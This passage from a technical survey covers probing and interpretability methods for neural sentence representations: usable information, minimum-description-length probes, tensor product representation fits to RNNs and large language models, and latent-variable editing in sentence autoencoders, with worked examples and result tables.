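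A definition was already available. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from encrypted messages. With unlimited computation, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, but to a reader without the key it is almost useless. They therefore restrict the predictor to a chosen family of functions V, such as all linear classifiers, and define

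H_V(T | R) = inf E[−log f[R](T)], taken over all f in V,

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T | ∅) − H_V(T | R).

The first line is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family V can approach. The second, the usable information or V-information, is how much the vector reduces that loss compared with predicting from no input (∅). If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer applies. For example, decrypting a message creates usable information, and a language model can create it by rearranging what is in a sentence. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which applies the measure to speech models, notes that reversibly scrambling the vectors can destroy usable information while leaving mutual information unchanged.

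For a linear family, the estimate is an ordinary linear probe's improvement in loss over guessing from label frequencies. The theory makes clear what that improvement measures and guarantees that, for suitably limited families, the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows. It doesn't determine which family to use, a choice that Hewitt and colleagues treat as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property. For example, the structural probe is based on the hypothesis that tree distance is a squared distance after a linear transformation.

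### Conditional probing

Comparing a model's score with a baseline can hide information. Suppose a vector recorded a word's part of speech only when the word was ambiguous. A probe on it would do worse than one on the word alone, since most words are unambiguous, yet the vector would contain exactly what the word lacks. Conditional probing, the method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, gives the baseline B to both probes:

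Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The first probe receives the baseline and the representation joined together, and the second receives the baseline and a block of zeros. If performance is the negative cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

This helps show whether ELMo's second layer looked worse than its first for parts of speech only because words were harder to identify from it, a question that selectivity left open. With linear probes and a simple subtraction of the baseline, the first layer contributed 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. When both probes also received the non-contextual word vector, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap came from word identity. For the type of link between a word and its head, the gap shrank by less than a third, from 0.18 bits (0.99 against 0.81) to 0.13 (1.00 against 0.87), so the second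 layer does make that property less accessible to a linear probe.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds an upper reference point. The floor ρ²_O is the share of variance that a set of simple inputs can predict, the ceiling ρ²_I is the share that the full input can predict, and R²_H is the probe's score. The normalised score is

U = (R²_H − ρ²_O) / (ρ²_I − ρ²_O).

The data-processing inequality, which made the original question trivial, provides the ceiling here. Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies, where both the ceiling and the floor can be calculated. When the data changed, the probe's R² dropped from 0.64 to 0.40, and a conditional-probing gain also roughly halved. But the ceiling had dropped from 0.82 to 0.47 while the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The data had become less informative, but the representation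 had not got worse. With grammatical labels in natural text, a researcher would have to estimate the ceiling, perhaps with a strong parser, and underestimating it would make U too high.

### Minimum description length

Usable information does not reflect how many examples a probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) accounts for this number by treating probing as data compression. A sender has the vectors and their labels, a receiver has only the vectors, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The uniform code, which does not use the vectors and treats all K classes as equally likely, takes n log₂ K bits to send n labels.

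The online code uses a probe. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both sides then train the same probe, from the same random seed, on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent and repeat until no labels are left. If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the total is

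L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1}), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Nobody has to send the probe's weights, because the receiver can reproduce them.

This invented example uses two sets of vectors and 16 labels from four classes. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Block | Uniform code (bits) | Vectors A: probability | Bits | Vectors B: probability | Bits |
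|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels 1–2 | 4 | no probe yet | 4.0 | no probe yet | 4.0 |
| Labels 3–4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Labels 5–8 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Labels 9–16 | 16 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | 32 | | 8.5 | | 14.6 |

Vectors A compress the labels by a factor of 3.8 and vectors B by 2.2. The two probes might be equally accurate after training on all 16 labels, but the code for A is shorter because its probe learns the pattern from fewer examples.

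Voita and Titov applied this to part-of-speech tagging with ELMo and the Penn Treebank, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The uniform code would need about 5,100 kilobits. The control task assigns each word a random tag.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real (kilobits) | Online code, random (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
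| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags, but their code was 75% longer. Accuracy on this layer ranked the tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten.

Code length also separated trained from untrained networks on semantic roles. Accuracy was 81.1% from the word vectors alone, 84.4% after a layer with random weights and 91.9% after the trained layer. The corresponding code lengths were 381, 365 and 212 kilobits, so the random layer shortened the code by only 16 kilobits, compared with 169 for the trained layer.

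A second method, the variational code, includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes units that add more bits than they save. It gave similar results. On ELMo's word vectors, pruning left 33 and 49 inputs to the probe's second and third layers for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the random tags.

The online code has no separate part that describes the probe, so Voita and Titov estimate the probe's description length as the online code length minus the final probe's loss on all the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that this was only a heuristic, since the code encodes only labels, not weights. The paper proves that a difference of this kind, called the regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. This supports reading the online code as a combined measure of fit and complexity, though the parameters' description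 length is relative to the training algorithm.

*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) uses a related argument about capacity. Memorising a million random binary labels takes a million bits. A linear probe with 1,538 parameters, stored at 32 bits each, holds at most 49,216 bits, so its training accuracy on those labels is at most about 63%. If it does much better on real labels, it can't have memorised them individually. It could still have learned a simple rule from word identity or position, so the argument rules out only one of the artefacts that control experiments test for.

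### Accuracy against complexity

Code length combines accuracy and effort in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off between them can be arbitrary. In the variational code, it depends on a prior over the probe's weights, which a researcher can choose to favour a particular kind of probe. They instead train many probes and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it as one number, but only within a fixed range of complexity.

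They measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions it uses, and by its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the labels and measured how accurately the probe could memorise them. Unlike a control task, this method can give different occurrences of the same word different random labels, and it scores the probe on its own training data.

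The plots are evidence against insisting on the simplest probe. When the nuclear norm is used to measure probe complexity, vectors that encode only a word's identity beat BERT's at every level of complexity for parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A very simple probe can use little except word identity, which those vectors encode in the most convenient form. The result is also partly due to the task, since a lookup table already gets 86% of English parts of speech right.

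Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues therefore switched to full dependency parsing, with a parser that cannot itself combine information across the sentence. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. BERT led in four of the five languages. In the fifth, Marathi, which had by far the smallest training set in the earlier 11-language study, fastText led by 0.27 to 0.25.

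### When a linear probe fails and a larger one succeeds

These measures can give opposite results for the same vectors. Suppose each vector contains a value a, which is +1 if the noun is singular and −1 if it is plural, and a value b, which encodes the verb's number in the same way. All four combinations are equally common, and the probe has to predict whether the noun and verb match in number.

Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the label is whether a and b match. A linear probe's score is w₁a + w₂b + c, which averages c over both the two matching cases and the two mismatching ones. The lowest cross-entropy it can reach is therefore 1 bit per label, the same as guessing. A quadratic probe can use the product ab, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this case in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, with a and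 b mixed into 64-dimensional vectors. The linear probe scored 0.501 and the quadratic probe scored 1.000.

| Measure | Result | Verdict on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1 bit | Fully present |
| Usable information, linear family | 0 bits | Unavailable |
| Usable information, quadratic family | 1 bit | Fully available |
| Conditional probing, quadratic family, baseline already contains a and b | 0 bits | Nothing beyond the baseline |
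| Online code, linear probe | At least about 1 bit per label | No compression |
| Online code, quadratic probe | 1 bit per label at first, near 0 once the probe finds the rule | Strong compression if it finds the rule early |
| Pareto frontier | Chance for simple probes, 100% for more complex ones | Available at a certain complexity |

All of these results are correct. The vector contains both numbers in linear form, but the probe has to compare them. The linear and conditional results are the most informative about whether the model has already compared noun and verb, because the mutual information would be 1 bit even if the model had only copied its input.

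Lee and Kondor found a similar pattern in three Pythia models. They trained linear probes for 30 properties on each of two tokens, a subject and a verb, and then trained classifiers on the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two agreed. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.733 to 0.755. One that could multiply two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.901 to 0.955. A full quadratic classifier, which is more flexible still, reached only 0.819 to 0.872 because it overfitted, so the rule that bigger probes are better depends on having enough data. Because the subjects and verbs came from different sentences, the result shows that features such as number can be decoded from each token's state, but not that the model had linked a verb to its subject.

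A linear probe's failure to recover syntax is only weak evidence that the syntax is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a non-linear version of the structural probe that recovered syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still advises researchers to use the least expressive probe they can unless they have a reason to use a more complex one.

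Lee and Kondor propose a principle for deciding which probes count as simple. They prove that, under mild conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer states that differ only by an invertible linear transformation and possibly a shift. A probe family should therefore give the same results after any such change of coordinates. If the family must also be a finite-dimensional space in which sums of probes are again probes, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree, such as 1 for linear probes or 2 for quadratic probes. Researchers can try these families in order of degree, but the theorem gives no reason to stop at a particular one. Only the requirement about sums excludes networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. These networks can also absorb a change of coordinates into their first weights, but the sum of two may need a wider layer. For layers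 before the last, the symmetry may hold only approximately.

Testing whether a model uses a property still requires choosing a family of functions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied causal abstraction, in which researchers map a network's internal states to the variables of a proposed algorithm and check whether edits to one have the matching effect on the other. They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible maps perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In the Pythia models they tested, the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the map's complexity reflected what the models had learned even when the match did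 not.

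## Rebuilding sentence vectors from words and roles

A probe predicts something about a sentence from its vector. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, assigning a role to each word in a sentence and trying to predict the whole vector from the words and roles. They usually test the tensor product representation, a formula that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987. It has fitted many networks well, but a good fit doesn't rule out that the network has an unrelated vector for every combination of word and role. The roles may also be positions, such as "second word", rather than grammatical functions.

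### Binding words to roles

Suppose "cats" has the vector [2, 1], "chase" has [1, 1] and "dogs" has [1, 3]. Their sum is [4, 5] for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so it cannot show which animals do the chasing.

A tensor product representation also gives each role a vector. Let the subject be [1, 0], the verb [1, 1] and the object [0, 1]. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector and arranges the results in a matrix. With a semicolon between rows, "cats" as subject gives

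[2, 1] ⊗ [1, 0] = [2×1, 2×0; 1×1, 1×0] = [2, 0; 1, 0].

The sentence's representation is the sum of one such matrix for each word:

| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | [2, 0; 1, 0] | [1, 0; 3, 0] |
| Verb | [1, 1; 1, 1] | [1, 1; 1, 1] |
| Object | [0, 1; 0, 3] | [0, 2; 0, 1] |
| Sum | [3, 2; 2, 4] | [2, 3; 4, 2] |

The two sums differ, and a procedure called unbinding can recover the subject from either. Multiplying the first matrix by the column vector [1, 0] gives its first column, [3, 2], which is "cats" plus "chase" because the verb's role vector overlaps with the subject's. Subtracting "chase" leaves [2, 1], which is "cats". The same steps on the second matrix give [2, 4] and then [1, 3], which is "dogs".

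The subtraction is needed because the verb's role vector is the sum of the other two. Three role vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, which means at least one is a combination of the others. If they were independent, each role j would have an unbinding vector u_j whose dot product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with all the others. For example, with the role vectors [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1], multiplying by [1, 0, 0] would give "cats" directly. McCoy and colleagues note that unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not quite independent.

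A real network's vectors have their own size and coordinates, so researchers flatten the matrix into a list of numbers and apply a linear transformation to it. The full formula for a network's vector h is

h ≈ W vec(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b,

where f_i is the vector of word i, r_i is the vector of its role, and vec is the flattening. The researcher decides which role each word has. Training then finds word vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the result as close as possible to the network's own vectors.

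The formula can easily fail to fit, because it allows only a narrow range of patterns. Suppose the items are letters and their roles are positions counted from the left. Then the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. The design of an ordinary network doesn't require its vectors to satisfy such equations.

### Six role schemes for strings of digits

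McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, first fitted the formula to recurrent autoencoders that compressed a string of one to six digits into a vector and then reproduced the string from it. They used digits because only the order matters in such a task. They tried six ways of assigning roles. To score each one, they replaced the encoder with the fitted formula, left the decoder unchanged, and measured how often it still produced exactly the right string, which they called the substitution accuracy.

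They also trained networks to reverse the string, to sort it, and to interleave it by alternating digits from its two ends. The table gives substitution accuracies, averaged over five training runs, for networks that read and write in one direction.

| Role scheme | Role of the 6 in 3116 | Copy | Reverse | Interleave | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Fourth | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
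| Right-to-left | Last | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Bidirectional | Fourth and last | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neighbours | After a 1, before the end | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Tree position | Right branch, then right branch | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Bag of words | Same as every other digit | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

For copying, bidirectional roles gave an accuracy of over 0.99, but this doesn't show that the network counts from both ends. Bidirectional roles include left-to-right roles as a special case, so in principle they must do at least as well, and left-to-right roles alone reached 0.87. A good fit shows that the formula captures what the decoder needs, but the formula may make distinctions that the network does not.

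The networks apparently kept only as much structure as their task required. A network that reverses a string of digits has to produce the last digit first, and its vectors fit roles counted from the end. Sorting does not depend on the original order, and a bag of words fits the sorting network's vectors almost as well as any other scheme.

None of the six schemes fitted the network that read and wrote in both directions, which copied only 83% of strings correctly. Only tree positions fitted the networks with a tree-shaped encoder and decoder. When McCoy and colleagues combined each type of encoder with each type of decoder, which scheme fitted depended more on the decoder than on the encoder.

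### Sentence encoders that resembled a bag of words

The same study then examined four sentence encoders of the time. Two were Skip-Thought and InferSent, which did badly on tests of who did what. The other two, both tree-based networks, were SPINN, which was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and a model trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers fitted the formula with five of the six role schemes, leaving out the one based on neighbours because a large vocabulary would produce too many roles.

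A bag of words did nearly as well as the best structured scheme for InferSent and Skip-Thought. Its error, as a share of the error on random vectors, was 0.19 against 0.16 for InferSent and 0.45 against 0.42 for Skip-Thought. The gap was wider for the tree-based encoders, at 0.27 against 0.17 for the sentiment model and 0.25 against 0.18 for SPINN.

To see whether these errors mattered, McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and checked how often they gave the same answers on the fitted vectors. On sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, structured roles had no marked advantage over a bag of words. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, agreement rose substantially, from 0.49 with a bag of words to 0.67 with tree positions for the sentiment model, and from 0.58 to 0.76 for SPINN. Tree positions may fit these encoders simply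 because the encoders were built around trees.

A test with analogies found some structure in all four encoders. If roles are positions counted from the left, then

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know",

because both sides reduce to "now" in third position. With positions counted from the right, nothing cancels so neatly. The researchers wrote analogies that should hold only under particular role schemes and measured how closely each encoder obeyed them. All four encoders fitted the bag-of-words analogies worst, and three of them fitted the bidirectional ones best. (The sentiment model fitted bidirectional and tree analogies about equally well.) Word order had left a trace in the vectors, but the words themselves accounted for most of what the formula captured.

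The sorting networks suggest that sentence encoders may have ignored structure because their training tasks rarely required it. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model which ignores word order had already done well on the inference data used to train InferSent and SPINN.

All of these comparisons depend on role schemes that researchers chose in advance. None of the schemes fitted Skip-Thought well, which could mean that it had little structure or that nobody had tried the right roles. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues removed the need to specify roles with a version of the method that finds them itself. McCoy and colleagues report that this version succeeded on recurrent networks that turn simple commands into sequences of actions. They still returned to preset roles in 2026 so that they could test how networks combine words with roles without also having to discover the roles.

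### Fixed sentences in recent language models

DISCOVER, the 2026 version of the method, extends it to seven large language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the hidden states of full stops. They tested the fit by giving the fitted vectors to decoders they had trained to rebuild a sentence from its full stop's hidden state. For sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher", they used three roles (subject, verb and object), and the decoders rebuilt every test sentence correctly.

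They had generated these sentences from 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and any noun could be the subject or the object, so its role could not be predicted from the noun alone. But the subject was always the second word and the object always the fifth. The researchers acknowledge that roles based on position would capture effectively the same information here, so the perfect score does not show that the models represent subjects.

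Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used an equally rigid template, "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They fitted the formula to vectors from three embedding models, which are trained specifically to represent sentences, and to the vectors at the full stop in three language models. The formula explained more than 90% of the variance for every embedding model and more than 60% for every language model. They suggest that the fit was weaker for the language models because their training doesn't require the vector at the full stop to summarise the sentence.

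The sentences differ in only three words, so the unexplained variance must also depend on those words. With this template, the formula adds one vector each for the subject, verb and object, but has no term for a particular pairing, such as how likely a chef is to see a linguist. Some of the unexplained variance, up to 40% in the language models, could therefore come from such pairings. Some could also come from the limited size of the fitted word and role vectors.

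Zhang and McCoy's main contribution is to calculate other tools from the fitted formula. For example, they made a linear probe for the subject without training it as a classifier:

1. Subtract b from the hidden state and apply W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, to get back an approximate matrix of words and roles.
2. Multiply by the subject's unbinding vector, as in the example with cats and dogs.
3. Compare the result with the fitted vector of every word, and choose the word with the highest score.

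Each step is linear, so they combine into a single matrix of probe weights,

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺,

where the rows of F are the word vectors, u is the subject's unbinding vector and I is the identity matrix. The probe's bias is −W_probe b. The calculated probes were about as accurate as trained ones at identifying the subject, verb and object. They still depended on labelled data, since fitting the formula had already required the subject, verb and object of every training sentence. What they add is a link between the probes. The subject probe and the object probe use the same word vectors and differ only in u, which suggests that the models represent a noun in a similar way in both roles.

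The researchers also fitted the formula to small recurrent networks that copied or reversed strings of numbers. In the networks with gated units, trained and calculated probes both did worse at some positions. Yet when the researchers replaced the encoders of all six networks with the fitted formula, the decoders produced the right string 99.97% of the time on average. This is further evidence that a linear probe can miss information that the network's own decoder uses.

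Zhang and McCoy also applied the formula to activation patching, in which a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. One prompt began "the linguist will see the student" and the other "the actor will see the student". Both continued "the student will be seen by the", so the model had to supply "linguist" or "actor". Copying the right state made the model switch from one noun to the other.

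They then calculated the state instead of copying it from a second run, using the formula to swap the subject in the state from a single prompt. Across all layers and token positions, the effects of the calculated states correlated with those of the copied states at 0.9998 or higher in three language models. A projection plot of sentence vectors shows similarly close agreement between calculated and actual differences.

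Correlations this high are easier to achieve than they look, because the two prompts differ only in one noun at a fixed position. The formula only has to predict how the state changes when that noun changes. It could do this with an unrelated vector for each noun in that position, and it would work equally well whether the role was defined as "subject" or "second word".

### Shared word vectors or one vector per combination

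The formula treats the subject "cats" and the object "cats" as the same word bound to different roles. A network might instead have learned a separate vector for each combination of word and role. McCoy and colleagues had argued that there would be too many combinations to learn, but a good fit does not show which of the two the network does.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows why, using a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. The 64 squares are the roles, and each has one of three fillers: empty, the current player's piece, or the opponent's piece. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the whole board from the model's hidden states, using a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and filler.

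The tensor product probe instead turns a hidden state into a matrix B and scores each combination as

rᵀBf,

where r is the vector for the square and f is the vector for its contents. It reached 99% accuracy, like the linear probes, with 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304. A standard compression of the linear probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the probe had found something more specific than redundancy among the 192 directions.

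Lee and colleagues then replaced the model's hidden states with artificial ones. They drew an independent random vector for each of the 192 combinations and added up the 64 that described the board. The probe again reached 99% accuracy, although the combinations shared no square or piece vectors. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when every combination has its own unrelated vector.

The learned square vectors did differ between the real model and the artificial states. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were for the real model, and 24% for the artificial states. This suggests the real model represents neighbouring squares in related ways. Editing the hidden states through the probe changed the model's predicted moves as intended, though edits with the ordinary linear probes worked equally well. Lee and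 colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores the board as a tensor product representation.

For language models, McCoy and colleagues tested whether each combination of word and role has its own unrelated vector. They left some combinations out when they fitted the formula, so the training sentences might contain "doctor" as an object but never as a subject. If "doctor" as subject had an unrelated vector, the formula would have no basis for predicting it. They confirmed this reasoning by building two networks, one whose encoder was a tensor product representation and one with a random vector for each combination. DISCOVER fitted both networks well on familiar combinations, but on new ones it succeeded only with the tensor product network.

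They also calculated how accurate the formula could be without any shared structure. Suppose three words in a sentence appear in unfamiliar roles. The best strategy is to place the familiar words correctly and guess the order of the other three. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so the expected accuracy is 1/6. For n words in unfamiliar roles, it is 1/n!.

In all seven language models, the fitted vectors for the full stops of two-clause sentences gave accuracy well above this baseline, except at the first layer of some models. DISCOVER also handled new combinations when the researchers fitted it to all the words of GPT-OSS's input in three grammar tasks. Its accuracy was 1.00 in each task on validation sentences with two unfamiliar combinations.

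For the full stops, success depended on how the researchers fitted the formula. If the word and role vectors have enough dimensions, the formula can learn a separate vector for each combination, so the researchers added a penalty for using more dimensions. In validation tests on three of the models, with five unfamiliar combinations, accuracy was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The result still holds, because no penalty could make the formula predict unfamiliar combinations correctly if the models' states had no shared structure.

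The test is strong evidence that the models combine words and roles systematically. It doesn't show how well they would handle a word in a role that was new to them, because the models were trained on ordinary text containing all these nouns, and the withheld combinations were new only to the formula. It also doesn't show whether the roles are grammatical roles or word positions, because the researchers used fixed templates so that withholding "doctor" as subject would also withhold it as second word.

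### Positions or grammatical roles

To separate grammar from position, the same study used sentences with varied structures, including passives, relative clauses and subordinate clauses. It compared two sets of roles for the full stops. In the positional set, each word's role was its distance from each end of the sentence. In the syntactic set, the role was the path of labelled links from the word to the root of the dependency tree (for example, "subject of the main verb").

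Positions did substantially better across the seven models. McCoy and colleagues had trained the decoders to rebuild sentences in word order, which might have favored positions, so they trained new decoders to write out parse trees instead. Positions still did better, presumably because a decoder can infer the grammar from word order. The perfect scores on simple subject-verb-object sentences are therefore more likely to reflect positions than grammatical roles.

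Surprisingly, the decoders often did better with the fitted vectors than with the model's own hidden states, on which they had been trained. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 0.71 with the real states and 0.96 with the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real states follow the formula with some noise, which the fitted vectors remove. But the formula also takes the sentence itself as input, so it can restore a word that the full stop's state encodes only weakly. The 0.96 shows that the decoder relies on directions that the formula describes, but it overstates how much of the sentence can be recovered from the state.

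Shen and colleagues' reversed probe, which they call an encoding probe, uses ordinary sentences from a speech corpus instead of templates. It predicts BERT's hidden state for each token rather than a vector for the whole sentence. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Its inputs are a non-contextual vector for the word and a group of syntactic features, including the word's part of speech, the type of link to its head and its depth in the tree.

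The syntactic features contributed something that the word vectors did not, but Shen and colleagues included the word's position and the sentence's length in those features, so part of the contribution could come from position. Removing only the dependency labels and tree depths would separate the effect of syntax from that of position.

The encoding probe also adds the contributions of word and role instead of multiplying them. Addition is enough to distinguish "doctor" as subject from "doctor" as object in a single token's state, which involves only one word and one role. It would not be enough for a sentence vector, because adding "doctor", "lawyer", "subject" and "object" gives the same total whichever noun has which role.

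### Editing roles in GPT-OSS

The best evidence for grammatical roles comes from experiments on GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. McCoy and colleagues gave it three grammar tasks: putting active sentences into the passive, changing past tense to present, and turning statements into yes/no questions. Changing the tense requires the model to find each verb's subject, because "helped" becomes "helps" with a singular subject and "help" with a plural one. GPT-OSS was 94% accurate on the passive task and more than 96% accurate on the other two.

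The researchers then replaced GPT-OSS's hidden states with fitted vectors at every layer, for all the tokens that varied between prompts. GPT-OSS itself had to produce the answer from these vectors, instead of the separately trained decoder used before. In the formula that worked best, each token's vector is a sum of terms for that token and all the ones before it. At "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", for example, the formula adds the terms for "the", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in this sum is a pair, "subject noun as represented at the verb", because the same noun may be represented differently at each later word.

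With these syntactic roles, accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task, including tests of arithmetic, logic and code. But roles based on position did almost as well on the grammar tasks, and the syntactic scheme had more roles (1,130 versus 993 for the passive and tense tasks) and therefore more adjustable numbers. The small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that syntactic roles describe the vectors better than positional ones.

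Editing the roles is a clearer test. To move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract the vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add the vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. They do this at every layer and at every token whose state should contain "clever".

In the tense task, they moved descriptions from the object to the subject. The model gave the intended output in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses. In some of the relative clauses, a verb also had to change from singular to plural to agree with the new noun, so the model was doing more than reordering the same words. The average success rate across 31 types of edit in all the tasks was 90.3%.

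When the researchers edited only the token they wanted to change, they could still replace one word with another almost as reliably, but edits that moved a word to a new role were much less successful. Information about a word's identity therefore seems to be stored mostly at that word's token, while information about structure is spread over several tokens.

These edits might still have worked by changing positions. To find out, McCoy and colleagues designed pairs of edits that move an adjective by the same distance but between different grammatical roles:

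- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. In the sentence with "behind the popular tutor" before the verb, the word moves from a phrase that describes the subject into the object. In the other, it moves from the object into a phrase that describes the object. If the model recorded only positions, the vectors for these two edits would be interchangeable.

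They were not. The researchers tested eight sets of such pairs, some with relative clauses instead of prepositional phrases. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time with the matching vector. With the other vector, they succeeded at most 7% of the time in sentences with prepositional phrases and between 0% and 61% of the time in sentences with relative clauses. A purely positional code cannot explain these differences, although the higher rates for relative clauses suggest that position still plays some part.

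This result may differ from the full-stop result because the researchers looked at different positions in the text. A full stop could mainly record word order, while the words themselves carry more grammar. The tasks also differed. GPT-OSS needed the grammar to answer correctly, and in the digit networks, the task had strongly affected which roles fit.

Even these edits do not separate grammatical roles from semantic ones. The main clause of every input sentence was active, so its subject was always the agent, the doer of the action. To test whether the role vectors represent subjects or agents, researchers could fit them to active sentences and then use them to edit passive ones.

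## Changing the latent variables of a sentence autoencoder

The role vectors that changed GPT-OSS's answers came from a formula fitted to words with labelled roles. With a sentence autoencoder, researchers need no such formula. They can change the compressed vector z, decode it and read the resulting sentence. If one part of z represents the subject, changing that part should change the subject and little else.

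### Interpolating, varying and swapping

Researchers change z in three ways. Below, a latent variable means one part of z, either a single number or a block of numbers.

- **Interpolation** decodes points between the codes of two sentences, as Bowman and colleagues did to test smoothness. Halfway between "a man is sleeping" and "a dog is running", the decoder might produce "a man is running".
- **Traversal** changes one variable and keeps the others fixed. When Felhi drew a new value for one variable, "people are sitting on the beach" became "a young man is sitting on the beach".
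- **Swapping** exchanges one variable between two sentences. In another of Felhi's examples, "a woman is talking on a train" and "people are sitting on the beach" became "people are talking on a train" and "a woman is sitting on the beach".

Interpolation is the weakest test of roles because it changes every variable at once. Traversal and swapping can provide evidence that a variable represents the subject if changing that variable reliably changes the subject but not the verb or object, and changing the other variables does not change the subject.

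Even then, the variable might only control the opening words, since most English sentences begin with their subject. Changing the variable for "In the park, a man is sleeping" would test this, because the subject comes later. Passives would help distinguish subjects from agents. In "the lawyer was helped by the doctor", a subject variable should change "the lawyer" and an agent variable should change "the doctor".

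### The attention-driven autoencoder

Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020), in *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, looked for such variables in a model trained without grammatical labels. Their VAE had 48 latent variables in three levels of 16. They trained it on 90,000 short sentences from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for testing inference. They then generated 100 sentences and redrew each variable ten times per sentence, which gave 48,000 pairs of original and altered sentences.

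Four variables mainly affected the verb, the subject, the direct object and the prepositional object, according to a parser and a program that extracts predicates and their arguments. The separation was incomplete, since redrawing the verb variable also changed the object, turning "a girl is holding a ball" into "a girl is riding a bike down the sidewalk".

Felhi's 2023 thesis simplified the model to four or eight independent variables, each of them a vector. The attention-driven VAE, or ADVAE, encodes a sentence in three steps:

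1. A transformer computes a vector for each word.
2. Each latent variable has a learned query vector, which is the same for every sentence. The query gives each word an attention weight and collects information from the words in proportion to those weights.
3. Two further layers turn the result into a mean and a standard deviation, from which the model samples the variable's value.

The decoder attends to the sampled variables the way a translation model attends to the words of the source sentence. The model is trained without parses, using the variational objective with a weight β on the KL term.

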